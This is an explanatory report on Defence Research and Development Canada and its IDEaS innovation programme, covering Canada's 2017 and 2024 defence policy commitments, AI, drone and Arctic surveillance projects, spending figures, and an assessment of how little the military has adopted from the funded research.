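# Defence Research and Development Canada under Canada's 2017 and 2024 defence policies

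## What is DRDC, and what did the 2017 policy ask of it?

Defence Research and Development Canada (DRDC) is the science and technology organisation of Canada's Department of National Defence (DND), the civilian department that supports the Canadian Armed Forces (CAF). Its staff run research centres, advise the military on technology, and pay companies and universities to work on defence problems. Two defence policies have framed that work over the past decade, *Strong, Secure, Engaged* of June 2017 and its April 2024 update, *Our North, Strong and Free*. The 2017 policy contains 111 numbered initiatives. Most concern people, equipment and bases, but a handful commit the government to research on Arctic surveillance, space technology and drones, and to research through Innovation for Defence Excellence and Security (IDEaS), a new $1.6 billion programme for outside innovators. All sums are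 in Canadian dollars.

### The organisation

An assistant deputy minister heads DRDC, which places it on the same tier of the department as the army, navy and air force. In 2017 the post was called assistant deputy minister (science and technology), or ADM(S&T) in official papers. The trade magazine Vanguard also called Marc Fortin, who then held the post, chief executive officer of DRDC, so a task for "ADM(S&T)" in documents from those years is a task for DRDC. The department has since renamed the post after the organisation. Komal held it in January 2025 (Komal 2025).

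In 2022, Defence Research and Development Canada had 1,300 employees and an annual budget of $397 million, including IDEaS. The Department of National Defence's *Overview of Level 1 Organizational Mandates and Priorities*, written after the 2024 policy, lists 1,500 employees and $400 million. If the two documents count the same things, staff grew by about 15% while the budget barely changed.

The scientists work in seven research centres, according to a 2026 Defence Research and Development Canada leaflet. The Atlantic centre in Nova Scotia does maritime research for the navy. Valcartier, in Quebec, covers information systems, optronics and combat systems, and Suffield, in Alberta, covers defence against chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The other four are in Ontario. Toronto studies human performance and medicine, and Ottawa studies the use of the electromagnetic spectrum for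 communications, sensing and electronic warfare. The Centre for Operational Research and Analysis advises commanders and officials, and the Centre for Security Science supports public safety and emergency management.

Defence Research and Development Canada (DRDC) presents these centres on its website separately from its programmes for funding outsiders, such as IDEaS and the Canadian Safety and Security Program. But DRDC also contracts out much of its own research. Industry and universities did most of the work, under an estimated 492 contracts, in the surveillance programme that DND's evaluators called the largest component of DRDC's defence research. It is more useful to distinguish the programmes by who comes up with the idea. DRDC decides what to study in its own programmes and then hires help, while under IDEaS it publishes a problem and innovators propose solutions.

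### The commitments and who got them

The policy's research commitments are in chapter 6, published online as the Department of National Defence's *A new Canadian approach to defence*. DRDC is built around laboratories. According to the chapter, government research labs often drove defence innovation in the past, but companies and universities now generate more of it, so the military needs a "fundamentally new approach". The largest research sum in the chapter, $1.6 billion for IDEaS, was therefore meant for people outside government.

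Over 20 years, that money averages $80 million a year, about a fifth of DRDC's 2022 budget. For scale, the government promised $62.3 billion in new defence funding over the same period. IDEaS was to use its share to build research clusters of academics and companies, hold competitions to solve specific defence problems, and introduce flexible procurement so that DND could commit early to being the first customer for a promising idea. The listed research areas are surveillance, cyber tools, space, alternative fuels, remotely piloted systems, data analytics and countering improvised bombs, with mental health and operational stress injuries marked as urgent.

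AI is not on that list, and the closest entry is data analytics. The government named AI soon afterwards in the list of 16 "key industrial capabilities" that accompanied its defence investment plan, as reported in Vanguard's *Minister Sajjan announces Defence Investment Plan 2018*. But that second list was a guide to where Canadian industry might specialise, and it gave DRDC no task. The 2017 policy did not promise that DRDC would work on AI, though its headings were broad enough to include it.

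The chapter also does not specify who was to do the research. It addresses each of these initiatives to "the Defence team", meaning all military personnel and civilian employees. The Department of National Defence assigned the work in its *Defence Plan 2018*, which covers the years to 2023 and is signed by the chief of the defence staff and the deputy minister. Under the plan, ADM(S&T) leads the whole science, technology and innovation effort, with IDEaS as "a central element". The plan's *Annex A* lists a lead office and supporting offices for each initiative.

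| Initiative | Commitment | Lead office | DRDC's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | Make Arctic surveillance a defence research priority | ADM(S&T) | Lead |
| 86 | Research new space technologies with allies, industry and universities | Royal Canadian Air Force | Support |
| 92 | Research remotely piloted land, sea and air systems | None of its own: merged into 105 | Lead, through 105 |
| 96 | Use procurement to encourage Canadian research in emerging technologies | None of its own: merged into 105 | Lead, through 105 |
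| 105 | Invest $1.6 billion over 20 years in IDEaS | ADM(S&T) | Lead |
| 109 | Develop Arctic surveillance technology with the United States | Strategic Joint Staff and the policy branch | Support |

DRDC thus led two of the 111 initiatives, 69 and 105, and supported about two dozen others, from naval sensors to cyber operations. After DND merged initiatives 92 and 96 into IDEaS, neither had its own office, budget or reporting line, and the sum attached to initiative 105 stayed at $1.6 billion.

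### Arctic surveillance

Initiative 69 concerns "joint intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance", or linking aircraft, drones, ships, submarines, satellites and people so that commanders see one combined picture. This is hard in the Arctic because the region is vast and thinly populated, satellite coverage is a problem at extreme northern latitudes, and the polar ionosphere, the electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, causes problems for sensors and radio. The North Warning System, the chain of unmanned radar stations that monitors the northern approaches for Canada and the United States, was also nearing the end of its service life.

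DRDC's answer was the All Domain Situational Awareness (ADSA) programme, which was already running when the policy came out. The *Evaluation of the All Domain Situational Awareness Program* (Department of National Defence, 2021) reports that the department's deputy head approved $133 million over five years in July 2015, from the department's existing budget. A May 2016 briefing described the money as "recently approved" (Department of National Defence, 2016). The *All Domain Situational Awareness (ADSA) S&T Program* (Department of National Defence, 2019) lists reasons for the programme that are unrelated to a policy review: longer-range, stealthier and faster weapons, changing ocean conditions, and more traffic in the North.

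Later official accounts muddle the order of events. The evaluators wrote that the deputy head had acted in July 2015 "in support of" the priorities of a policy that came two years later. Contract announcements in 2018 mentioned the $133 million directly before a sentence about the new policy, so a reader could easily mistake it for new money. The Defence Plan's promise of "continued support" for Arctic surveillance research is more accurate.

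There is little sign that Initiative 69 sped up the work or did much else beyond giving an existing programme a place in national policy. Spending rose from about $6 million in the two fiscal years before April 2017 to almost $105 million in the next three, but this increase was planned from the start. The approved budget already rose from $3 million in the first year to $43 million in the fifth. DRDC spent roughly half of what it had budgeted for the first three years, matched its annual budgets in the last two, and finished the planned five years having spent about $22 million less than budgeted. A one-year extension brought total spending to $115.6 million by January 2021.

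The contracts show what the money bought. The first four, worth about $8.3 million, came in October 2017 (Department of National Defence, *Government of Canada Announces Contract Awards for All Domain Situational Awareness*, 2017). Awards for underwater surveillance and further Arctic research followed in April 2018 (Department of National Defence, *Government of Canada announces contract award to Cellula Robotics Ltd*, 2018; *Government of Canada announces contract award to the University of Waterloo*, 2018). Two more contracts, totalling $46.2 million, came in February 2019. Raytheon Canada received $31.2 million and the Space Flight Laboratory at the University of Toronto received the rest (Department of National Defence, *Government of Canada announces contract awards for research and development*, 2019). SpaceQ, a Canadian space news site, reported that these two contracts would pay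 for two polar radars and three microsatellites.

DND's evaluators found the most progress in air surveillance, where they considered over-the-horizon radar the most promising project. This radar bounces signals off the ionosphere to detect objects beyond the curve of the Earth. Progress in surveillance on and under the water was moderate. In the evaluators' survey, 73% of respondents were satisfied with the quality of the knowledge and potential solutions, and 54% with the timeliness. Most of the output was still experimental, and virtually all interviewees said that nobody could judge its value for operations until it had gone through feasibility tests. The department was reviewing itself and research staff were among the people it asked, so the favourable ratings are somewhat less trustworthy than the criticisms.

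The programme also drew many criticisms. DRDC launched it without a proper planning phase and started some projects before deciding what they were for. The $133 million included nothing for extra salaries, so existing scientists did the work on top of their other duties. Contracts above $25,000 took more than five months on average to process, and where crews can work only in summer, a late approval can mean losing a whole season. The military had not set clear priorities for the North and was slow to decide which projects to stop. The evaluators hoped that a follow-on programme, Defence of North America, would develop the better projects further.

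### Space and remotely piloted systems

There is much less public information about the other two research commitments. Under Initiative 86, the government promised "cutting-edge" research on new space technologies to make Canada's military satellites and related systems more resilient. The air force led the initiative, with support from DRDC. There appears to be no public record of a DRDC programme, budget or completion date specific to it, so it is impossible to say whether the promise was kept.

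DRDC did space research in these years. The clearest example is the 2019 order for three microsatellites, although the money came from the Arctic programme and the purpose was surveillance of the North. DRDC's *Impact Report 2025* lists the launch of the Gray Jay satellites among the year's milestones. These are probably the same three, which would mean they took about six years to go from contract to orbit. Gowling WLG's *Building on Budget 2025* notes that DND has more recently also put space problems to outside innovators through IDEaS, in challenges named Shields Up! and Launch the North.

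Initiative 92 promised research on "remotely piloted land, sea and aerial capabilities" in collaboration with industry and universities. It was then merged with IDEaS, and there seems to be no public accounting of it as a separate commitment. Other offices led related work, with the vice chief of the defence staff responsible for the general development of remotely piloted forces and the air force responsible for the aircraft. Outside IDEaS, the evidence of DRDC's work again comes from the Arctic programme. SpaceQ's *Contracts awarded in support of new defence policy* describes one of the four contracts of October 2017, under which the company C-CORE was to use radar carried by a high-flying, long-endurance uncrewed aircraft. This work is relevant, but one surveillance project falls far short of a research effort across land, sea and air. Whether IDEaS filled the gap depends on the projects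 it later funded.

### Autonomy and lethal force

The 2017 policy comes closest to addressing autonomous weapons when it discusses remotely piloted systems. It says that technology "has the potential to lead to increasing levels of autonomy" in such systems, and that Canada will continue to take part in international discussions of the issue. Its one firm promise on the subject is that the CAF will keep "appropriate human involvement" whenever it uses systems capable of lethal force.

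The promise mattered in practice because initiative 91, on the same page, commits the government to buying an armed drone capable of precision strikes. But its wording is loose, and the passage doesn't define "appropriate". A person who approves each strike would satisfy the promise, and arguably so would a person who sets the rules in advance and supervises a machine that picks its own targets. The promise also covers only the use of weapons, so it doesn't limit the kinds of autonomy that DRDC or its contractors may research.

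The promise was also not assigned to anyone. It appears in the running text, outside the numbered initiatives, so it has no entry in the Defence Plan's list of responsible offices. The closest initiative, number 93, was for DND to promote international norms for the responsible and lawful use of remotely piloted systems. The department deleted it from the plan, noting that its policy branch would follow the lead of Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry. The policy branch kept a more general task of supporting Canada's part in international policy discussions.

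Canadian specialists have not settled the matter since. The CDA Institute (2026), which works to educate the public on defence, reported on an expert event about autonomous systems in the CAF, where topics included ethical concerns about lethal force without human intervention.

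## How does IDEaS work, and what AI and autonomy projects has it funded?

*Researchers, innovators sought for defence, security challenges* (Silva, 2018) reports that Marc Fortin, the head of DRDC when the 2017 policy came out, developed the concept for IDEaS and that discussions were under way by late 2016. The government announced the programme with the policy in June 2017 and launched it on 9 April 2018 with 16 "challenges", the programme's term for the problems it publishes. DND modelled it on similar programmes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The 2018 challenges included developing lighter ballistic protection for troops and finding ways to recruit and keep more women in the military.

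The Department of National Defence's launch announcement, *Innovation for Defence Excellence and Security (IDEaS) Program* (2018), lists eight elements. Five remain as ways for innovators to get money or a trial. Two are now part of running a challenge: ideation, in which innovators and operators refine a problem together, and the integrator, an in-house expert who follows a project. The eighth, a staff exchange called Mobility, is no longer listed.

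### From a military problem to a funded project

A challenge begins with a client. This is usually a senior organisation within DND and the CAF, such as the navy or the special forces command, but it can also be a partner such as the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police. The client submits a problem for which it might later buy a solution. According to the Department of National Defence's *Evaluation of the IDEaS Program* (2023), DRDC collects and ranks these problems, then passes a selection to the IDEaS office, which does not develop challenges itself. Many of the programme's analysts told the evaluators that the CAF was far removed from the ranking.

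DND then publishes a call for proposals, which describes the problem without prescribing a solution. Companies, universities, non-profits, provincial and local governments, and individuals can apply to most calls.

The rules for *Cognition and trust*, a 2026 call from the Department of National Defence (DND), show how selection works. Subject-matter experts, who may include outside consultants, check each proposal against mandatory criteria and score it on others. Proposals that pass go into a pool, from which DND can choose on broader grounds, such as whether the work would duplicate something Canada already has planned, how well it spreads investment across military uses, and what it would do for economic growth. DND may fund one proposal, several or none, and applicants cannot appeal.

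Applicants disagree about how easy it is to apply. Many of the six innovators interviewed by DND's evaluators found the process easy and clear. *GROUNDS 2025 Triple Helix* reports that many roundtable participants called it too cumbersome, and that larger companies could outsource it. The six interviewees had all worked with the programme already, which may explain the difference.

Each funded project gets an integrator, a specialist who advises the innovator and looks for places in the military where the result might fit. Milestone reviews at set points assess whether the solution is viable, and the outcome determines whether the project can receive a larger sum.

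Competitive Projects, the main element of IDEaS, fund work in stages. Under the rules at the time of the 2023 evaluation, a company with an early concept could get up to $200,000 for six months. If the concept proved sound, the company could get up to $1 million for another year to develop it. The small first stage lets DND try several approaches to the same problem and drop the weak ones before spending much on them.

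In 2024-25 the programme raised the combined limit from $1.2 million to $6.75 million, according to the Department of National Defence's *2024-2025 IDEaS Annual Report*. Where a project starts depends on its solution readiness level, a nine-step scale of maturity. (Newer official pages use "technology readiness level", also with nine steps.) The Department of National Defence's *Competitive Projects* describes three stages:

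- **Conceive:** up to $250,000 over six months, for solutions that enter at levels 1 to 3.
- **Design:** up to $1.5 million over 12 months, for those that enter at levels 4 or 5.
- **Build:** up to $5 million for a prototype and tests, for those that enter at levels 6 to 9.

Almost all of the increase is in the building stage, officially called "Component 2". Some projects had already moved into this stage in 2023-24, but a company with a working prototype can now apply for the largest sum without first going through the two smaller stages.

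DND is also testing a way to buy the results. The department's *Procurement and Operationalization of Innovation and New Technology* describes a pilot, known as POINT, in which the call for proposals for selected challenges includes an option to purchase a successful solution at scale. The government does not have to use this option. Canadian Defence Review carried a notice for a challenge with a potential follow-on purchase of up to $20 million.

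### The five funding elements

The other elements support work ranging from early university research to trials of nearly finished products. The Department of National Defence's *How IDEaS works* gives the current ceilings for Competitive Projects and Innovation Networks.

| Element | What happens | Readiness levels | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive Projects | Innovators develop a solution in stages | 1 to 9 (1 to 6 in 2023) | Up to $6.75 million |
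| Innovation Networks | Teams from at least three organisations do research together | 1 to 6 | Up to $3 million (up to $1.5 million in 2023) |
| Contests | Innovators compete for grants over one or more rounds | 1 to 6, or 6 to 7 | Varies by contest |
| Sandboxes | Innovators demonstrate prototypes to military users and scientists | 6 to 7 | Prizes of up to $1 million |
| Test Drives | A military client tests a nearly finished product | 7 to 8 at entry | $39.5 million for four projects by March 2024 |

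The 2023 evaluation puts Contests at levels 6 to 7, but the Department of National Defence's *2023-2024 IDEaS Annual Report* puts them at levels 1 to 6. The lower range matches the recent contest on North American defence, which was open to early-stage work.

In a Sandbox, innovators operate their own equipment in a setting that DND provides, while experts watch and comment. In a Test Drive, IDEaS pays for the product and the military client runs the trial with its own people, so a good result is better evidence that the military could use the product. Such results are also much rarer. IDEaS approved four of the 13 requests for Test Drives it received between 2018 and March 2024.

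### Artificial intelligence

Jaspinder Komal, the head of DRDC, wrote in the 2024-25 annual report that the programme's work that year "centered on applying artificial intelligence (AI) across defence challenges", but AI was less prominent in Competitive Projects than in the other elements. The three Competitive Projects challenges highlighted for the year concerned switching between mobile networks, combining ground and satellite communications, and identifying biological agents in the field.

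Three of the four approved Test Drives involved AI. Canadian Forces Intelligence Command tested Ecopia's software, which makes maps from satellite images and picks out objects such as cars, ships and buildings. The trial ended in May 2024, and the published lesson was that automated extraction can "significantly accelerate" the analysis of map data and reduce analysts' workload. TerraSense Analytics tested MIST (Multimodal Input Surveillance and Tracking), which searches video from drones and other sensors for people, vehicles and other objects and tracks them. That trial ended in August 2024, and DND concluded that combining data from several sensors improves detection and tracking in cluttered surroundings. Canada's special forces tested a cyber defence platform from Sapper Labs that uses AI to find harmful activity on networks.

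These findings are encouraging but limited, because the annual reports include no error rates, hours saved or comparisons with unaided analysts. The reports also do not break down the $39.5 million, which covers a heating project at a base in Kingston as well, so the cost of the Ecopia and TerraSense trials is unclear.

"Lighting the Path with AI" funds research to help police, firefighters and paramedics. DRDC's Centre for Security Science runs it with support from IDEaS, which selected six research networks to build tools that analyse emergency data, spot trends and help responders decide what to do. Each network can receive up to $2 million over three years, but DRDC's *Canadian Safety and Security Program Innovation Networks Applicant Guide* gives a planned total of only about $9 million, or an average of $1.5 million per network. Every network must include a provincial, territorial or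 municipal body to represent the users. Funding can run until June 2027, so it is too early to judge the results.

The Fast Forward contest, launched in October 2024, is much smaller. According to Canadian Defence Review's *Deadline extended*, DND wanted models that use public information, statistics and machine learning to forecast flashpoints and emerging threats around the world. Ten innovators received $25,000 each. DND expected to announce the winners in the fall of 2026, but it does not appear to have done so yet.

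AI became a more explicit subject of the large Competitive Projects in 2026. SpaceQ reported that DND opened a challenge in April, "Multi-modal AI for advanced situational decisions", for systems that combine satellite images, telemetry and other data into a real-time picture for the military. It offered up to $6.75 million in phased funding. The official notice, CanadaBuys' *Multi-modal AI for Advanced Situational Decisions*, allowed proposals at any readiness level. Carleton University's *Department of National Defence* (2026) describes another challenge, open in June and July, for AI that turns existing urban infrastructure into a network of passive sensors and detects anomalies.

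### Drones and autonomous systems

IDEaS is now responsible for the 2017 commitment to research remotely piloted systems, but much of the programme's most visible work has been on defending against drones.

Fifteen innovators from five countries took part in the 2024 counter-drone Sandbox at Suffield, Alberta, where they tried to detect and defeat small drones. Three companies incorporated in Canada shared $1.75 million in prizes. AIM Defence came first, and DARIT Technologies and Prandtl Dynamics tied for second. The 2025 event moved to Ottawa, where 19 innovators tried to detect drones among buildings. DARIT won $1 million, and Prandtl and OBJEXIS won $375,000 each, according to the Department of National Defence's *Minister McGuinty congratulates innovators, announces $1.75M prize winners* (2026). DARIT and Prandtl's repeat wins may reflect steady progress or a small field of Canadian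 companies.

DND scheduled another Sandbox at Suffield for September and October 2026. The department's *Counter uncrewed aerial systems (urban) sandbox 2027* (2026) invites innovators back to Ottawa in July 2027 for another $1.75 million in prizes. The department is particularly interested in cheap sensor networks and detection beyond the line of sight.

IDEaS also pays for counter-drone ideas that are not ready to demonstrate. In the fall of 2024 it selected 12 concepts and offered each $500,000 over nine months, or $6 million in all. The best could receive up to $2 million more over another 15 months. The Department of National Defence's *Applicant Guide for a Counter Uncrewed Aerial Systems (CUAS) Concept Development Project* states that applicants are expected to continue by other means after that, since the funding is not meant to carry a product to commercial production.

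Counter-drone work is only partly AI or autonomy research, since a new radar or acoustic sensor can win a Sandbox prize without much of either. The Robot Round-up contest is a clearer example of such research, with $3.9 million for eight finalists to demonstrate advanced robots and ways of controlling them. In 2026 DND also sought cheap range-finding and targeting equipment for small drones through the "True North precision" challenge. One purpose was to support indirect fire, such as artillery fire at targets the gunners cannot see.

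The largest recent contest supports NORAD modernization, Canada's plan to renew its part in the air and maritime warning system it runs with the United States. DND launched it in November 2024 and gave 19 semi-finalists $1 million each. The Department of National Defence's *IDEaS NORAD Modernization S&T contest* lists five topics:

- quantum technologies
- autonomous systems, including navigation and cooperation between people and robots in the air, on land, at sea and underwater
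- counter-drone technology
- Arctic mobility and navigation, which can include uncrewed vehicles
- power and energy for Arctic sites

Therefore, not all of the $19 million is spending on autonomy. The contest has three rounds. Semi-finalists present their progress a year after selection, and the best then compete for a grand prize. DND expected to name winners in late 2026, but as with Fast Forward, no announcement seems to be public yet.

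These projects make some progress towards the 2017 commitment on remotely piloted systems. They cover land, sea and air, at least nominally, though IDEaS addresses such problems one at a time.

### Safety, testing and trust

IDEaS has published at least three challenges on whether people can rely on AI or autonomous systems. The oldest is *Autonomous Systems for Defence and Security*, subtitled "Trust and Barriers to Adoption". It gave six university-led networks almost $1.5 million each, about $9 million in total. McMaster University led a project on measuring trust in an autonomous medical adviser, York University led one on trust between soldiers, civilians and robots, and Concordia University led one on keeping groups of uncrewed vehicles working through faults and cyber attacks.

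The University of Calgary's network, AutoDefence, studied how to improve autonomous systems' decisions, how much mental effort these systems demand of human teammates, and how machine learning might predict what people will do. *UCalgary chosen for IDEaS Micro-Network* (Goodman, 2021) reports that the lead researcher's group had published seven papers by August 2021, near the end of the second year of the three-year network. DND wanted papers and trained researchers, among other outputs, so the papers count as progress, but they don't show that the military changed how it tests or uses autonomous systems.

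In that challenge, DND treated a lack of trust largely as an obstacle to adoption, although it also invited work on reliability. "Cognition and trust", whose call closed in June 2026, gives more weight to the risk of too much trust. DND warned that operators may trust AI too much as well as too little, and mentioned poor data, bias, hallucinations and enemies who exploit a system's weaknesses. It wants a way to measure an operator's trust in real time and adjust it to an appropriate level. The method must be independent of the autonomous system, and researchers must test their solutions, for example in software simulations.

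This is relevant to the 2017 promise of "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force. A person who approves whatever the machine recommends is involved, but is not much of a check on it. The challenge has a modest budget. DND expected to spend $4 million in total, with at most $1 million per network until March 2028. A single project in the multi-modal AI challenge could receive more than that.

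The call for the third challenge, "Reliable AI Sensor Fusion for Real-World Missions", closed in July 2026. Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors into one picture. According to another notice from Carleton University, DND wants a "Fusion Compliance Engine" that automatically enforces classification rules, legal limits and policy while an AI system combines the data. It might, for instance, keep secret material from people without clearance. Despite the word "reliable" in the title, this goal is more about following rules than about whether the AI correctly identifies what its sensors detect.

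## Has IDEaS spent its money, and has the military adopted the results?

IDEaS has awarded about a fifth less than the 2017 promise implies. By the official measure, around 80% of its projects lead to something useful for defence or security. However, that measure counts advice as well as purchases, and there is little public evidence of purchases.

### Budgets and spending

The promised $1.6 billion, an average of $80 million a year, comes from two types of funding that Parliament approves. Vote 1 pays for contracts, which IDEaS uses for Competitive Projects, Sandboxes and Test Drives. Vote 10 pays for grants and contributions, which go mostly to universities. IDEaS uses these for Contests and Innovation Networks.

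Parliament usually approves this money for one fiscal year, from April to March. Any money left at the end of the year lapses, meaning the department loses its legal authority to spend it, unless the Treasury Board Secretariat agrees to move it to a later year. The Secretariat oversees departmental budgets.

The Department of National Defence's 2023 evaluation of IDEaS gives the figures for each year, here in millions of dollars:

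| Fiscal year | Vote 10 budget | Vote 10 spent | Vote 1 budget | Vote 1 spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017-18 | 0 | 0 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 2018-19 | 12.0 | 0 | 27.1 | 29.1 |
| 2019-20 | 14.0 | 2.7 | 65.2 | 66.0 |
| 2020-21 | 21.0 | 12.5 | 61.1 | 50.8 |
| 2021-22 | 28.0 | 16.5 | 55.0 | 47.4 |
| 2022-23 | 27.0 | Not available | 54.9 | 49.9 (to October) |

By March 2022, IDEaS had spent $31.7 million of the $75 million budgeted for grants and contributions, or 42%. Contract spending was much closer to budget, at about 91%. Programme staff told the evaluators that the unspent $43 million in grant money had either lapsed or moved to later years, but the evaluation does not show how much the programme lost for good.

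Staff partly blamed COVID-19, which emptied university laboratories, but $23 million of the $43 million was already unspent by March 2020. Their other reasons better explain the early years. They said IDEaS had concentrated on Competitive Projects, which use contracts, and had issued too few relevant challenges for the grant money.

Thin staffing may also have contributed. Overhead came to 6.2% of the programme's funding, compared with 9.3% at Innovative Solutions Canada, a similar federal programme. The evaluators said this looked efficient, but that the overhead budget seemed too small for the number of challenges IDEaS first took on. After the first call for proposals drew far more applications than expected, the programme cut the number of contracts it awarded.

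The balance has probably shifted towards grants since then. In 2024-25, the 19 grants in the NORAD contest and five agreements for research on crossing minefields in Ukraine totalled $24 million, more than IDEaS had spent from Vote 10 in any year up to March 2022. Competitive Projects received $11.2 million. The comparison is rough because recipients may draw an award over more than one year.

Awards and spending are easy to confuse in the official figures. The Department of National Defence's annual report for 2023-24, for example, uses "total investment" and "total funding awarded" for the same sum. According to the evaluation, IDEaS had "invested" over $314.2 million by August 2022, about $39 million more than the spending in the table. The table leaves out Test Drives, which account for $22.7 million of the gap according to a footnote. The rest is probably money that IDEaS had promised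 but not yet paid. The $39.5 million committed to Test Drives is almost exactly the size of the whole gap, though the dates of the figures do not quite match.

By this broader count, IDEaS had awarded $387.2 million by March 2024, including $57.0 million in the sixth year. (The report also gives "more than $380 million" for the first five years, but subtracting the sixth year from the total leaves only $330.2 million.) The Department of National Defence's next annual report adds $63.3 million for 2024-25, bringing the total to about $450 million over seven years, or $64 million a year.

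Comparing this with the $80 million average is slightly unfair, because the budget started small and about $5 million a year goes to overhead. Up to March 2023, awards equalled 89% of the money budgeted for contracts, grants and contributions. But awards in the next two years were well below the 2022-23 budget of $82 million. To use the full $1.6 billion by 2037, when the programme's funding ends, IDEaS would need to award roughly $90 million a year.

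The promised amount has also become less clear. The evaluation gave it as $1.6 billion in March 2023, but the departmental results report for 2024-25, from the Department of National Defence (2025), describes a 20-year programme with "over $1 billion" and does not explain the new wording. The change does not prove that the government cut the budget, since $1.6 billion is also over $1 billion. At the average pace so far, awards would reach about $1.2 billion by 2037.

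### The 2023 evaluation

DND's review branch carried out the evaluation, the programme's first, and did most of the research in the second half of 2022. The evaluators read more than 40 documents, compared IDEaS with programmes in eight other countries, and interviewed six innovators and nine programme managers. They also surveyed the programme's clients and analysts, and 19 clients (54%) and 23 analysts (61%) replied.

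In groups this small, one person can move a result by four or five percentage points. Some questions had even fewer answers. The evaluation reports that 93% of clients thought the potential solutions accurately addressed their problems, a figure that 14 out of 15 people would give but no number out of 19 would. The programme also supplied the list of clients, and all six innovators had worked with the programme, so the evaluators probably heard little from companies that gave up or never applied.

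Still, several results were good. Every challenge drew proposals (the target was 80%) and led to at least one project (the target was 75%). All the surveyed clients who answered the question thought their challenges were or would be beneficial to the military. All six innovators said they would apply again if a challenge suited their work.

IDEaS also reached the small and medium-sized companies it was meant to attract, which received half of all funding up to March 2024. Universities received 30% and large companies 17%. These figures suggest that the programme did not favour large companies, although some of the innovators interviewed believed it did.

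By March 2024, Competitive Projects had received 2,589 proposals for 64 challenges, or about 40 each. These figures are more reliable than the survey results because they come from programme records. They are less impressive than they sound, however, because IDEaS offers companies money to develop their own ideas, so some proposals are to be expected for any challenge.

The main criticism was about how DND chose the challenges. Of the analysts surveyed, 74% disagreed that IDEaS had the strategic direction it needed to rank challenges. Managers said that relying on the wider DRDC organisation to supply challenges was the biggest obstacle to issuing the most relevant ones. Programme staff and clients also said that DRDC's processes diluted the challenges, which they blamed on an outdated understanding of innovation outside government.

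This is largely one side of an internal dispute, as IDEaS is part of DRDC and none of the 15 interviews was with the DRDC staff who rank the problems. But on a related point, two-thirds of the analysts disagreed that the programme had enough contact with DND and the CAF, a criticism that is hard to dismiss because it reflects on their own work. Managers said long projects and the regular turnover of military staff made it hard to keep clients interested.

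The innovators had similar complaints. All six wanted more contact with the clients who might eventually use their products, and half wanted more feedback from the programme. They valued the integrators but found them hard to reach. Managers agreed that there were too few integrators.

### Advice or adoption?

The Department of National Defence aims for at least 20% of IDEaS projects to result in "useful advice, adoption, integration or eventual procurement". It reports 79% for 2022-23, 79.5% for 2023-24 and 81.6% for 2024-25.

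These results are weak evidence of whether the military uses what IDEaS pays for. A project that gives the navy useful advice by showing why a sensor will not work counts the same as one that puts a new sensor on every ship. DND's published results do not separate the two, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 81.6% is advice.

Most of what the military has gained from IDEaS is probably advice. According to a note in the Department of National Defence's evaluation, the military "began to benefit" when projects finished their second stage and delivered solutions for consideration. If the department counts results the same way, a project can be called a success even if no one adopts its solution. The 2024-25 results report credits a challenge on small wind turbines for the Arctic with "valuable data and insights" about using less diesel, but does not mention a purchase.

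Such advice can be worth paying for because it can stop the military from buying equipment that does not work, and surveyed clients rated the programme highly for passing on knowledge. But a target that counts advice and equipment as the same result is too easy to meet. The Department of National Defence's *2026-27 Departmental Plan* (2026) still sets the target at 20%, a quarter of what the department reports achieving.

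The department has a second measure for the same long-term goal: the share of senior defence and security leaders who are satisfied that IDEaS meets their scientific and technical needs, with a target of 75%. This would be a useful check on the first measure, but the 2024-25 results report does not include it among its indicators. In the 2022 survey, 60% of the programme's own analysts disagreed that IDEaS had effective ways to track its progress.

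The evidence that the military buys the results is much weaker. Reevely's October 2023 article, *National Defence's IDEaS program nurtures military tech that the military doesn't buy*, quoted a DND spokesperson as saying that no IDEaS product had reached mass adoption, though some were close. That doesn't rule out small purchases, but it contrasts sharply with the official success rate of about 79%.

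Few projects had reached a military trial. In the annual report for 2023-24, the head of DRDC wrote that more than 20 technologies had become ready for testing. The Department of National Defence lists only four that advanced to testing in the first five years, when IDEaS funded 664 projects. The low number means that few products were close to a purchase, but it does not prove failure, because many of the projects were early research and could not have been ready by then.

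After a completed trial, the next step may be more research funding. In the fiscal year when Ecopia finished its Test Drive, IDEaS signed a contribution agreement with the company to demonstrate AI for analysing map data in defence. The agreement suggests continued interest, but it is not a purchase for regular use.

### The economic impact study

The programme also commissioned a study of its effect on the economy, completed in July 2022. According to the Department of National Defence's summary, IDEaS invested about $215 million between 2018 and the end of 2021. The study estimated that this money added about $270 million to Canada's gross domestic product (GDP) and created more than 1,800 jobs. It also estimated total economic output at $428 million, but GDP is the better measure because output normally counts the same goods more than once as they pass between companies.

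Estimates like these usually trace how money moves through the economy as companies buy supplies and pay wages. They are reasonable evidence that the spending supported work in Canada, but poor evidence that IDEaS was a good use of the money, because most other spending on Canadian companies and universities would produce a similar effect. To judge the programme, one would need to know what the same $215 million would have achieved elsewhere, and how much of the research the companies would have done anyway.

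The study's larger figures are projections. In one scenario, companies would earn $902 million from products that IDEaS helped to develop, adding about $1 billion to GDP and creating more than 7,000 full-time jobs. This depends on companies finding customers. Some of the technology has civilian uses, but equipment that only the military can use will bring in revenue only if a military buys it.

### From project to purchase

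The 2017 policy promised flexible procurement. In the programme's third year, Vanguard's *Building a defence innovation ecosystem* still reported that DND and the CAF were expected to buy some projects directly through a separate call for proposals. But IDEaS managers told the evaluators in 2022 that buying the solutions had not been part of the programme's initial scope. The evaluation reports that innovators' most common question was "what happens next?" and that the programme had "no clear answer".

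This looks like a gap between the policy and the design of the programme. IDEaS could pay for research, but a military client that wanted to buy a prototype had to find money in another budget and start a new process through normal government procurement. One chief executive, who spoke to Reevely anonymously, said that sending successful projects into the regular system was lethal to their prospects. He argued that companies making equipment that civilians may not legally own cannot survive if the military does not buy it.

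Similar complaints came up at three industry roundtables in 2024, in Montréal, Fredericton and Ottawa. Grounds (2025) reports in *Perspectives on the Innovation for Defence Excellence and Security Program* that the lack of a purchase option deterred many participants, and that some learned of it only when their projects were well under way. Others still found IDEaS useful as a small company's first contact with the government. Black Arcs, a company that uses AI to model complex decisions, told Reevely that comments from defence staff had helped it improve how its software presents data. Neither source draws on a representative sample, but both accounts match what the programme's managers said.

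The evaluators did not examine procurement, which was outside their scope, and none of their three recommendations required DND to create a route to purchase. They noted that the department had already acted on an earlier recommendation about moving innovations into use, mainly through workshops, closer contact with IDEaS and an event where innovators show their work. These measures can make the military more aware of a product, but they do not provide money to buy it.

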